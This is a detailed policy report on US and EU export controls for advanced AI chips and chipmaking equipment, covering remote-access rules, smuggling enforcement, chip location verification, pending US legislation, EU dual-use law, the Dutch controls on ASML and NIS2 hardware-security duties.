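The main argument for the rule is that physical controls make little sense without it. If a company can train the same model on the same chips in Osaka, stopping the chips at China's border costs American sellers money and mostly just changes where the training happens. The withdrawal of the control on model weights strengthens this argument, because BIS can no longer use that control to stop the finished model from leaving the country where it was trained.

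The opposing argument is that it is safer to let a rival rent chips than buy them, because the owner can switch off a rented chip in a crisis and the chip cannot end up in a military laboratory in China. Beijing also has less direct control over a data centre in Japan than over imports of the H200, so the argument for keeping China dependent on American technology is stronger for rentals than for sales.

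A licence requirement with case-by-case review can accommodate both views. BIS could approve rentals on condition that the owner keeps records and cuts off access when told to, and refuse those where the owner is a front. Whether it does so will depend on officials who did not write the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS now has to decide what counts as a linked data centre or a recommender system.

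### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been working on a more direct answer, the Remote Access Security Act. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 and sent it to the Senate (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026). By March, lawyers at Latham & Watkins were advising companies on how to prepare for it (*What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026).

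The bill would add remote access to the activities that the government can control under the Export Control Reform Act, alongside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. BIS could then require a licence for the rental itself, without having to find a shipment or a change of use. This could close the gap for data centres in the United States, and it would give BIS a firmer legal basis for controlling existing services than threatening to withhold future chips. The bill would not set a threshold or require a licence for any particular customer, so BIS would still have to write the rules.

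## How the rules are enforced and whether chips can be tracked

BIS learns of most sales only if someone applies for a licence, so enforcement starts with the seller. Before shipping AI chips, a seller checks the buyer's name against the Entity List, finds out where its ultimate parent company is based, and looks for warning signs, such as an order for 2,000 chips from a company founded three months ago or a delivery address that belongs to a freight company.

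These checks work best on the first sale. Nvidia sells many of its data-centre chips to server makers, which may sell to distributors, which sell to others. The last distributor may know only its own customer and has less to lose than Nvidia. People who divert chips often take advantage of this. A company in a country where the sale needs no licence buys servers, names itself as the end user, and resells them to a buyer in China, sometimes through a third country.

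### Customs and inspections abroad

An exporter in the United States files an electronic declaration with the value, destination and recipient of the goods. Customs officers can hold a shipment that looks suspicious, but they can open only a small share of the boxes. They never see chips flown from Taiwan to Malaysia, so BIS depends on local officials enforcing local law for those shipments. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or tranship AI chips of US origin.

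BIS can also send an officer to the buyer, either before it grants a licence or after the goods arrive. The officer counts the servers, compares them with the paperwork and asks who uses them. In 2025 BIS had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, and one covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. If that officer inspected one site every working day, they would make about 250 inspections a year, and they also have to check aircraft parts, machine tools and everything else on the control list. BIS also sends agents from the United States, but the November 2026 rule has added to the work by extending the chip licence requirement to five countries, four of them in Southeast Asia.

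Congress gave BIS about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, up from $191 million the year before. That is the price of fewer than 8,000 H200 chips at $30,000 each, and it has to cover licensing as well as enforcement. In April 2026 experts told lawmakers and S&P Global (2026) that staff shortages in export control were among their concerns about the competitiveness of the US chip industry. The shortages also affect honest exporters, who wait longer for licences.

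### Fines and prosecutions

BIS can fine a company without going to court, and it doesn't have to prove the company knew it was breaking the rules. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments of chipmaking equipment to SMIC. The equipment was worth about $126 million, so the fine was close to the legal maximum of twice the transaction's value.

The Department of Justice prosecutes criminal cases and must prove that the defendant acted wilfully. The maximum sentence under the Export Control Reform Act is 20 years in prison. According to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), prosecutors under the current Trump administration have charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations.

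The two departments also claim that export control penalties have increased eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. They give no totals, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the $300 million fine BIS imposed on the disk-drive maker Seagate in 2023, under Biden. If the claim refers to total fines, eighteen times the Seagate fine alone would be $5.4 billion.

One of the smuggling cases has produced convictions. In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s, using false paperwork to hide what the goods were and where they were going. More than $50 million of the scheme's funding came from China. Investigators could reach Hsu because he lived and traded in the United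 States, unlike a broker in Shenzhen.

### Estimates of diversion

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so estimates rely on partial evidence, including press reports of individual deals. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist used such evidence to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They gave a range because they had to guess some of the quantities involved.

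The top of that range is at least 20 times the bottom, so the median deserves little weight on its own. The Hsu case involved roughly 5,300 chips at $30,000 each, or about 4% of the median, so either prosecutors have found only a small part of the trade or the median is too high. The median is also seven times the number of H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had lawfully received by mid-August 2026.

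The official figure from November 2026 is based on prosecutions. In the six investigations, the US Department of Justice alleges smuggling worth "billions of dollars". If this means at least $2 billion, all spent on chips at $30,000 each, the cases involve at least 67,000 chips or so. This is a rough minimum for alleged smuggling. The number actually smuggled could be higher or lower, because the figure leaves out schemes that investigators missed but may include chips they intercepted, and most of the allegations have yet to be tested in court. The figure also covers several years, so it can't confirm or refute an estimate for 2024.

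### Megaspeed

The largest publicly known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that split off from a Chinese gaming business in 2023. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products. That sum would buy up to 67,000 chips, so any estimate of diversion could depend heavily on where Megaspeed's chips are now.

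The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June, and the same month BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Department of Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The request for records came at least four months after the case opened, and possibly more than a year after, although a company can move servers out of a building in a day.

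When the New York Times published its report, Nvidia said it had found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted the chips. It had stopped selling to Megaspeed four months earlier, but a seller can drop a customer under investigation without having evidence against it.

Accounts differ on why the Commerce Department stopped its inquiry into Megaspeed. The New York Times reported that the department stopped after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*. The official account is that the case passed to prosecutors, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) also attributes the pause to the Department of Justice. Both accounts could be true, because the lawyer and the prosecutors could have contacted the department in the same weeks. Senior Democrats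 on two House committees asked the Commerce Secretary to provide records that could settle the matter by 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

As of 11 November 2026, there were no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia. BIS had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List either, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) notes. Renting chips to Chinese customers was generally not an export at the time, so prosecutors would probably need evidence of chips physically going to China, a concealed Chinese parent, or false statements to a seller or an investigator.

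On 12 November Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials have accused the executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). Nvidia's board voted unanimously on 22 November to reinstate Huang, and an independent investigation continues (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Restores Jensen Huang as CEO After 11-Day Leadership Gap*, 2026).

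Two House committees interviewed Huang on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him two days later. Huang denied sharing sensitive information. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* (2026) reports that some lawmakers accused him of lying about Nvidia's sales in China. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China despite the restrictions. None of this establishes where Megaspeed's chips are, but the hearings revived bills that would require sellers to determine the location of the chips they sell.

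### Measuring distance by delay

A chip can help prove where it is by answering a message quickly. A trusted server, which the chipmaker or a government could run, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number ensures that nobody could have prepared the answer in advance. The server measures how long the exchange takes.

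No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request was sent, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay.

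Suppose the server is in Singapore and a company says its chips are in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply through fibre. A 10-millisecond reply means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server, which rules out Hong Kong and every city in mainland China. Radio signals travel through air about one and a half times as fast as light in fibre, so a cautious inspector would raise the limit to 1,500 kilometres, which still rules out the same places.

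A slow reply proves much less. If the answer takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen, or it could be in Johor behind a congested network. The method can therefore show that a chip is where it is allowed to be, but not that it has been diverted. An owner who tampers with the connection can add delay but can't remove it, so tampering makes the chip look farther away. To make it look closer, the owner would have to extract the chip's secret key and answer from somewhere else, so the check is only as reliable as the protection of that key.

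Using response times to check a chip's location is harder near China's border. Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to show that a chip in the city had not crossed the border. Ordinary network delays could easily use up that time, so checks in northern Vietnam would need servers very close to the chips. Malaysia is farther from China, and checks there could work with much longer delays.

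A fast reply also doesn't show who is using the chip. A processor in Johor could pass every check while its owner rents it to Tencent, so location checks cannot replace the customer checks in the November 2026 rule on remote access. Each check shows only where the chip is at that moment, and someone could fly it to China the next day. A chip that stops responding might be in China, in a repair shop or in a secure network with no internet connection. The checks would still show inspectors which sites to visit first, which is useful because there are so few inspectors.

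### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has been considering a tracking requirement since May 2025. As first introduced, the Chip Security Act would have given the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips for export. On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version by 42 votes to 0, according to the *Chip Security Act* page on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. The new version extends the deadline to a year and gives the Commerce Department a choice of methods.

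One method is inspection, through periodic audits or stock counts at the site approved for the chips. Another is attestation, in which a company certifies that it can account for all its chips. A draft filed with the House Rules Committee would allow this only for companies with US headquarters, and their subsidiaries, that keep continuous and secure control of the hardware. Microsoft could meet that condition because it runs its own data centres, but not a distributor, which gives up control of the chips when it sells them. The third method is a signal from the chip, such as the timed reply described above.

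In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but not random ones. An owner who knows the date can prepare for the visit. Rehman is a blogger without legal training, but the point is sound, and officials could fix the problem by choosing the dates themselves. Rehman also objects to the deadlines. If the bill became law in December 2026, basic measures might not apply until December 2027. A study of stronger measures could take until December 2028, and the Commerce Department could then wait until December 2030 to require them.

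Under the committee's version, companies would also have to tell BIS when a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after allowing a reasonable time for repairs. If a million chips were covered and 1% failed a check in a given month for innocent reasons, BIS would receive 10,000 reports and would need a way to sort them before sending anyone to investigate.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the main industry lobby, opposes the bill. In *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (3 March 2026), the association's president, John Neuffer, called the proposed on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that they could damage global trust in American chips. This criticism applies less to the version the committee approved three weeks later, because audits and attestations need no change to the hardware.

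Nvidia is a member of the association, but its engineers may disagree with it. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his word alone is weak evidence. But in December 2025 Nvidia also announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in. Chips can therefore already be roughly located when their owner cooperates, but it is harder to build a check that works when the owner is trying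 to deceive it.

Other companies support the bill. Six of them argued in a letter that better verification would bring faster export approvals and larger deals, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. The sponsors make a similar case. In a March 2026 letter published by Senator Cotton's office (2026), they conceded that "no tool is foolproof" but asked the Commerce Secretary to begin some of the measures without waiting for Congress.

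The bill's best chance is the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last one needed, agreed on 3 December to attach three chip bills to the act. A senior House Republican released the text on 8 December. It includes requirements for companies to track their chips, which Techkoll says come from the Chip Security Act. According to a former US official cited by Shepardson and Freifeld, the package would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and oblige the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access. As of 9 December, both chambers still had to vote on the act.

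### Whether tracking is a back door

The association's warning about trust had a precedent. On 31 July 2025, two weeks after the US government had promised to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in the chip, meaning hidden ways to get into a system or control it. The regulator published no technical evidence but cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking features on exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature.

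Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should never have back doors or "kill switches", because attackers could find and use them too. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in access for officials that the US government promoted in the 1990s. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government abandoned the project.

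Reber's argument is strong against a remote off switch but weaker against a location check. To answer a timed message, a chip needs a secret key and a way to sign a number. It does not have to reveal a customer's data, accept commands or stop working. Nvidia's H100 already has such a key, which customers use to confirm that the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware. A signed identity can improve security by helping buyers detect counterfeits.

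Even a simple location check carries some risk. Any flaw in the software that answers the messages would be present in every chip that runs it. Records of where thousands of chips are would interest thieves and foreign intelligence services. A buyer in Germany would also have to trust that a later update could not make the check more intrusive. Chipmakers could reduce these risks by publishing the code, letting outside researchers test it, and keeping it separate from the parts of the chip that handle customers' data. The EU's product security rules would also apply to such features if companies sold them in Europe.

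The Chinese government wanted companies to buy Huawei's chips, so its questions were convenient, and it would probably have raised them in some form without the bill. Other buyers may have better reasons for the same worry, since they cannot easily verify what an American company has built into its hardware. Audits and attestations avoid this problem, but BIS lacks the inspectors for audits, and attestations depend on the signing company's honesty.

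Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. This would be much closer to the kill switch Reber warned about. It might leave smugglers with useless hardware, but a legitimate user, such as a hospital in Munich, could also lose the use of its chips if the licensing server failed or US officials withdrew a licence during a trade dispute.

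## What European export law covers

The German data-centre operator also has to follow EU law whenever its servers leave the Union. The main text is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), usually called the Dual-Use Regulation. Its control list has covered the most powerful AI chips since November 2025. The regulation mostly deals with what crosses the EU's outer border and contains almost nothing on who owns a buyer inside the EU or who rents the chips in a European data centre.

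### Who needs a licence and who decides

Article 3 requires a licence to export any item on the EU control list. The exporter is normally the company that holds the contract with the foreign buyer and has the power to send the goods out of the EU, so a freight company that only carries them doesn't need a licence. A company that emails controlled chip technology to a customer in India is also an exporter, and so is a traveller who takes a listed item out of the EU in their luggage.

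Brokers and providers of technical assistance have narrower duties. Suppose a broker in Paris arranges a sale of H100s from Taiwan to Kazakhstan. Because the chips never enter the Union, the broker needs a licence under the regulation only if the French authorities have warned it that they may be meant for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. If the broker already knows of such a use, it must report it to the authorities. The same rules apply to a company that installs or repairs listed equipment abroad.

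Many exports don't need an individual application. A general authorisation called EU001 lets exporters send most listed items to close partners such as the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom. Large companies can get a global licence that covers many shipments to several countries. To sell H100 servers to a new customer in Malaysia, the German operator would probably have to apply to BAFA for an individual licence.

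The EU writes the common list of controlled items, but the member state where the exporter is established, not the European Commission, decides whether to license each sale. This is because the EU treaties give the Union control of trade policy but leave national security to each member state, and an export licence involves both. Before approving a sale, the licensing state must consult any other member state that has refused an essentially identical one in the past three years. If it still approves the sale, it must explain why.

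Member states rarely refuse exports. In 2024 they turned down 487, worth €0.2 billion, according to a Commission report circulated within the Council of the EU. That is about 0.25% of the value they authorised. The report can't break down global licences by item and destination, although they made up 47% of authorised value. If companies export AI chips under global licences, the published figures won't show where the chips went.

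### Goods that are not on the list

Article 4 is a catch-all for unlisted goods. An exporter needs a licence for any dual-use item if its national authority has told it that the item may be meant for:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can deliver them;
- a military end use in a country under an arms embargo; or
- parts for military goods that someone exported from the EU without permission.

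An exporter that knows of such a use must tell the authority and wait for its decision. Member states can also require a licence when the exporter has grounds to suspect such a use. Finland has done this and the Netherlands has not, according to the European Commission's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026).

The military part of the catch-all covers only building an item into weapons or other listed military goods, or using it to make, test or maintain them. It would probably not cover a Chinese intelligence service using A100s to sort intercepted messages.

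The embargo condition is a bigger obstacle. The EU's arms embargo on China comes from a political declaration that European leaders made after the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989. The regulation counts only embargoes imposed by a decision or common position of the Council of the EU, a decision of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding UN Security Council resolution. On that wording, the military catch-all does not seem to apply to China.

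Article 9 also lets member states write their own lists for reasons of public security or human rights, and Article 10 lets other member states use those lists. If the Netherlands lists a machine, it notifies the Commission, which publishes the entry. Germany can then require a licence from a German company that wants to export the same machine, but only if it warns the company about the intended use.

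The Commission published its latest collection of national dual-use control lists in July 2026. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) notes that the entries apply to all destinations outside the EU unless they state otherwise.

### The limit for AI chips

The codes on the EU list show where each control came from. In 3A501, the 3 stands for electronics, the A for equipment and components, and the 5 for the 500-series. A 0 in place of the 5 would mean the entry came from the Wassenaar Arrangement. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* lists 16 entries in the 500-series, 11 of them in electronics. The Dutch industry network Holland High Tech cites a Financial Times report that this was the first time since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine that the Commission had acted without international consensus.

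Entry 3A501.a.16 covers chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more, calculated with the same formula as in the United States. The threshold dates back to Finland's 2024 national list. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* explains that Finland and the Netherlands were among the states that adopted such lists before the EU did.

Nvidia's A100 has a TPP of 4,992, which is above the US limit of 4,800 and below the EU limit of 6,000. That figure is the chip's speed on 16-bit numbers, 312 trillion operations a second, multiplied by 16. The table compares the A100 with four other Nvidia products, using Nvidia's speeds for dense matrices.

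| Product | TPP | Above the US limits in 3A090.a | Above the 2025 EU limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 (small data-centre card) | about 1,940 | Yes, because of its density | No |
| A100 | 4,992 | Yes | No |
| L40S (data-centre card) | about 5,860 | Yes | No |
| RTX 5090 (gaming card) | about 6,700 | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | Yes | Yes |

The EU entry has no performance density threshold, so it doesn't cover the L4. It also has no exception for consumer products, so a shop in Munich needs a licence, at least in principle, to sell an RTX 5090 to a customer in Turkey. Exporting A100s in bulk does not require a licence under this entry.

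Entry 4A507 covers computers, circuit boards and components that contain at least one chip above the limit. A server with eight A100s has a combined TPP of nearly 40,000, but 4A507 doesn't cover it because no single chip reaches 6,000.

The dealer would still have to check entry 4A003, an older control on computers that are fast at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for simulations. Its limit is 70 "weighted teraflops". Each A100 can do 19.5 trillion such operations a second, so a server with eight can do 156 trillion. The EU formula multiplies this by 0.9 for "vector processors" and by 0.3 for others, which gives about 140 or 47 weighted teraflops. The server's status could therefore depend on whether the A100 meets the definition of a vector processor, which refers to the size and number of a processor's internal registers.

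Programmable chips have a separate entry because the buyer can rewire their circuits after purchase and TPP doesn't describe them well. Entry 3A502.i covers equipment if the small lookup tables that make up its programmable logic have a total of 1.8 million or more inputs. A board with two chips, each with 150,000 six-input tables, just reaches this threshold.

### An error in the official example

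The technical notes to 3A501.a.16 include a worked example in which one of the two figures is wrong. According to the European Commission, a chip can reach the limit of 6,000 with 750 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The first figure is correct, since 750 × 8 = 6,000. The second should be 375 trillion, because 300 × 16 is only 4,800, which is the US limit. The drafters probably adapted the US text, which gives 600 and 300 trillion, and changed only the first number.

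The A100's 312 trillion is above the figure in the example but below the correct one, so an exporter who relies on the example would think the chip needs a licence. The limit and the formula should prevail because the example only illustrates them, but a careful exporter could ask BAFA to confirm the classification in writing.

In June 2026 the Commission corrected errors in eight language versions of the list, including the Dutch and Swedish ones. According to the Council of the EU's copy of the correction, the other versions are not affected, so the English example did not change.

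### Chipmaking tools

Entry 3B501 brought much of the American list of chipmaking equipment into EU law, including controls on selective etching and metal deposition. It also covers the masks that carry the circuit pattern in an EUV scanner and pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off the masks.

The most important change for lithography scanners is to one constant in the formula for a scanner's smallest feature. The older Wassenaar entry, 3B001, sets it at 0.35, while the US formula uses 0.25. At 0.35, the result for ASML's immersion scanners is 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres, so they fall outside the 45-nanometre limit. Entry 3B501 adopts the US figure, which brings the same machines within the limit, and they need a licence if they also meet the 1.50-nanometre alignment test.

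### The November 2026 update

Delegated Regulation 2026/2288 replaced the list on 20 November 2026. AEB reports that it added equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for making EUV masks, and for cleaning wafers one at a time. It also expanded the range of chips covered by 3A501 and added power switches and a type of rotary encoder, a sensor that measures angles.

The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) describes the new computing items as certain advanced chips and electronic assemblies, including chips with "one or more digital processing units". That phrase would fit almost any processor, and the 2025 entry already used it. An exporter needs the performance limits, which neither account gives. The update also changed some existing technical limits, so an exporter has to take the figure for any chip from the new text.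 Neither account mentions a correction to the faulty example.

Companies had little time to adjust. A Council working party discussed drafts in January and April, but the papers were restricted, according to the Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026). The Commission announced the new list on 14 September, and the European Parliament and the Council then had two months to object. The final text appeared in the Official Journal one day before it took effect.

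The United Kingdom planned similar changes for 1 December 2026, including updated controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing. The government attributes them partly to the UK's "wider international commitments" in a notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026). Like-minded governments are evidently coordinating their lists even where members of the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot agree.

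### The Dutch controls on ASML

The Netherlands controlled ASML's immersion scanners two years before the EU did. EUV scanners were already on the Wassenaar list, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to sell them to China. The first Trump administration lobbied against such a sale, and in 2019 the Dutch government let a licence for a Chinese customer expire. ASML has never delivered an EUV scanner to China.

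The old Wassenaar formula left out immersion scanners, so the Dutch government had to write a new rule for them. In January 2023 the United States reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan on restricting chipmaking tools. The Dutch rule followed on 1 September under Article 9 of the Dual-Use Regulation. It covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion models, and some deposition equipment. The rule sets technical limits without naming ASML or China, and requires a licence for exports to any destination outside the EU.

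US pressure continued. ASML had licences to deliver some machines to China until the end of 2023, but the Dutch government partly revoked one licence shortly before that deadline. Bloomberg reported that US officials had asked ASML to cancel some of the shipments. The United States also began to require US licences for two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, bound for advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government added both models to its own control list, which returned the licensing decision to the Netherlands. It added some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

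The Dutch list still covers equipment that the 2025 EU entry does not. ASML rates the alignment of the NXT:2000i at 1.4 nanometres and that of the NXT:1980i at 1.6, so the EU limit of 1.50 covers only the newer machine. A company needs a licence to export the older one from the Netherlands because of the national rule.

The current dispute is about a bill in the US Congress that could further restrict ASML. On 30 November 2026 the EU warned Washington against coercive measures aimed at European makers of chipmaking machines, according to dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, defended Europe's controls as effective and insisted there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026).

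Even if Šefčovič is right, the dispute would remain, because "leakage" suggests machines reaching China without permission, and American critics also object to sales and services that Dutch law permits. US officials have pressed the Dutch government since 2024 to restrict the maintenance of machines already in China. ASML has a lot to lose from tighter restrictions, since China accounted for more than a third of its sales in 2024. Washington can apply strong pressure because BIS exempts Dutch shipments from its rule on foreign-made chipmaking equipment and could withdraw the exemption.

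### Where European law stops

The EU has no foreign direct product rule. If TSMC makes an AI chip in Taiwan and ships it to Beijing, EU law doesn't apply, even though TSMC printed the chip with a Dutch machine. The EU would have at least as good a technical basis for such a rule as the United States has, because every leading foundry outside China depends on ASML. But it would have to defend the kind of extraterritorial jurisdiction that European governments have often opposed.

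EU controls also generally end once the goods have reached the approved buyer. BAFA can require that buyer to promise not to resell a server without permission, and can refuse later licences if the buyer breaks the promise. But a second buyer who never dealt with a European company has made no such promise.

European export law has no test based on where a buyer's parent company is headquartered. When a German operator sells H100 servers to a Chinese-owned company in Dublin, it must state in its commercial documents that the servers need a licence if they leave the EU. The operator doesn't have to ask who owns the buyer. The Dublin company can then use the servers for its parent's work without exporting them.

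Whether renting out chips needs a licence depends on the definition of "export". The regulation covers goods that leave the EU's customs territory, and software or technology transmitted or made available electronically to people outside it. A customer in Shenzhen who trains a model on chips in Frankfurt does not receive the chips, and normally receives no listed software. The trained weights leave the EU when the customer downloads them, but the 2025 list does not include model weights.

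The German operator could therefore rent all 2,000 of its H100s to Tencent without a licence from BAFA. If BAFA warned the operator that the customer was designing missiles, the rules on technical assistance might apply, because they define such assistance to include "any other technical service". That use of the rules is untested, and lawmakers wrote them with engineers and consultants in mind. The only chip control on the operator's ordinary commercial rentals is the one that the US Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in November 2026.

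### The stricter rules for Russia

EU law on exports to Russia is much broader. It consists mainly of sanctions under Regulation 833/2014, which the EU tightened sharply after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The sanctions ban exports of everything on the dual-use list, with narrow exceptions. They also ban exports of a long list of other technology that could strengthen Russia's military or industry. This second list covers processors, memory and other chips by customs category, so the ban applies to a cheap washing machine controller as well as an H100.

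The sanctions also include several tools that the Dual-Use Regulation lacks. When EU companies sell certain sensitive goods to most other countries, their contracts must forbid resale to Russia. EU companies must also make their best efforts to stop subsidiaries abroad from undermining the sanctions. The nineteenth sanctions package, which IHK Würzburg's *Newsletter 3.11.25* (2025) dates to late October 2025, banned high-performance computing services for customers in Russia, including GPU rental. A European data centre may still rent GPUs to a company in Shenzhen.

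Some organisations face still tighter limits. On 25 November 2026 the Council added 15 Russian entities to the list of those linked to Russia's military and industrial complex, according to the Council of the EU's *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Russia’s military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* (2026) reports that the Council also removed one entity after "credible assurances" that the entity would not trade sensitive goods with Russia. Companies outside Russia can also be listed. The July 2026 package included 14 from mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026).

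These measures show that the EU can regulate resale, subsidiaries and rented computing when its members agree. Sanctions need the support of all 27 governments. The governments agreed to sanction Russia after it invaded Ukraine, but similar measures against China, one of the EU's largest trading partners, would be far harder to agree on.

### Whether the EU should issue the licences

One argument for central licensing is that it would make decisions more consistent. Two member states can assess the same Chinese buyer differently, and a group with subsidiaries in both has some freedom to choose which subsidiary signs the contract. The duty to consult applies only after a refusal, so it doesn't help when the more lenient state receives the first application. Central licensing would also pool expertise that is now divided among member states. The 487 refusals in 2024 average 18 per member state,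 and a small licensing office may never have assessed a large AI cluster.

A European authority would also be harder to pressure. The United States could negotiate with the Dutch government alone over ASML, although the outcome affected suppliers across Europe, including the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf, which make the optics and lasers for EUV machines. If the EU made the decision, the United States would have to negotiate with a bloc that has a market of about 450 million people.

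The main argument against transferring export licensing to an EU body is that licensing decisions rely on intelligence. A national intelligence service that knows a buyer is a front for a weapons laboratory may tell its own country's licensing office but not a body that answers to 27 governments. A government may also be unwilling to let others approve or block a sale that affects its own security. Because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, a full transfer of licensing would be open to legal challenge and might require a treaty change.

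National controls can also take effect sooner than EU ones. The Dutch controls on immersion scanners took effect more than two years before the EU entry. A central authority might have waited for the EU list, or for the most reluctant member state. But one country's speed helps only if the company that matters is based there, as it is in the Netherlands for lithography. AI servers can be exported from any member state, and until November 2025 most member states had no specific control on them.

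The Commission has so far concentrated on the common list. According to Holland High Tech, it argues that uniform EU controls are more effective and transparent, and let companies compete on equal terms. PwC's *EU Commission* describes how the Commission has also begun evaluating the whole regulation, with company surveys and a public consultation.

A more modest reform would keep national licences but require member states to consult one another before they approve large exports of AI chips, as well as after a refusal. This would reduce the risk that an exporter picks the most lenient licensing office, and governments could still withhold their intelligence sources. It wouldn't help with chips that stay in Europe but serve customers elsewhere, because under the current definition of "export" there would be no licence application to discuss.

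## Whether European law covers the security of hardware in critical infrastructure

European law partly covers the security of hardware in critical infrastructure. Several laws require the operators of hospitals, power grids and data centres, and the companies that make their equipment, to guard against tampering, flaws and breakdowns. None of these laws is specific to AI chips, so the duties that apply to a given chip depend on who runs it, who uses it and when it went on sale in the EU. Export licensing does not affect these duties, because it applies to goods that leave the EU.

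These laws protect the integrity of hardware more than its availability. A data-centre operator must plan for a failed server, but apart from emergency powers in the EU's Chips Act, nothing obliges anyone to sell the operator a replacement chip.

### What operators must do under NIS2

The broadest of these laws is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), usually called NIS2. It binds companies and public bodies in 18 sectors, including energy, health and digital infrastructure, and generally applies to those with at least 50 employees. It lists cloud and data-centre providers under its highly critical sectors. For the largest operators, member states must set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

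Article 21 lists ten minimum measures, several of which apply directly to hardware. Operators must keep track of their equipment, buy and maintain it securely, plan how to keep running after a failure, and manage risks from suppliers. The measures must follow an "all-hazards" approach that includes fire, theft and power cuts, so a data centre that left its server hall unlocked would break the law even if its firewalls were excellent.

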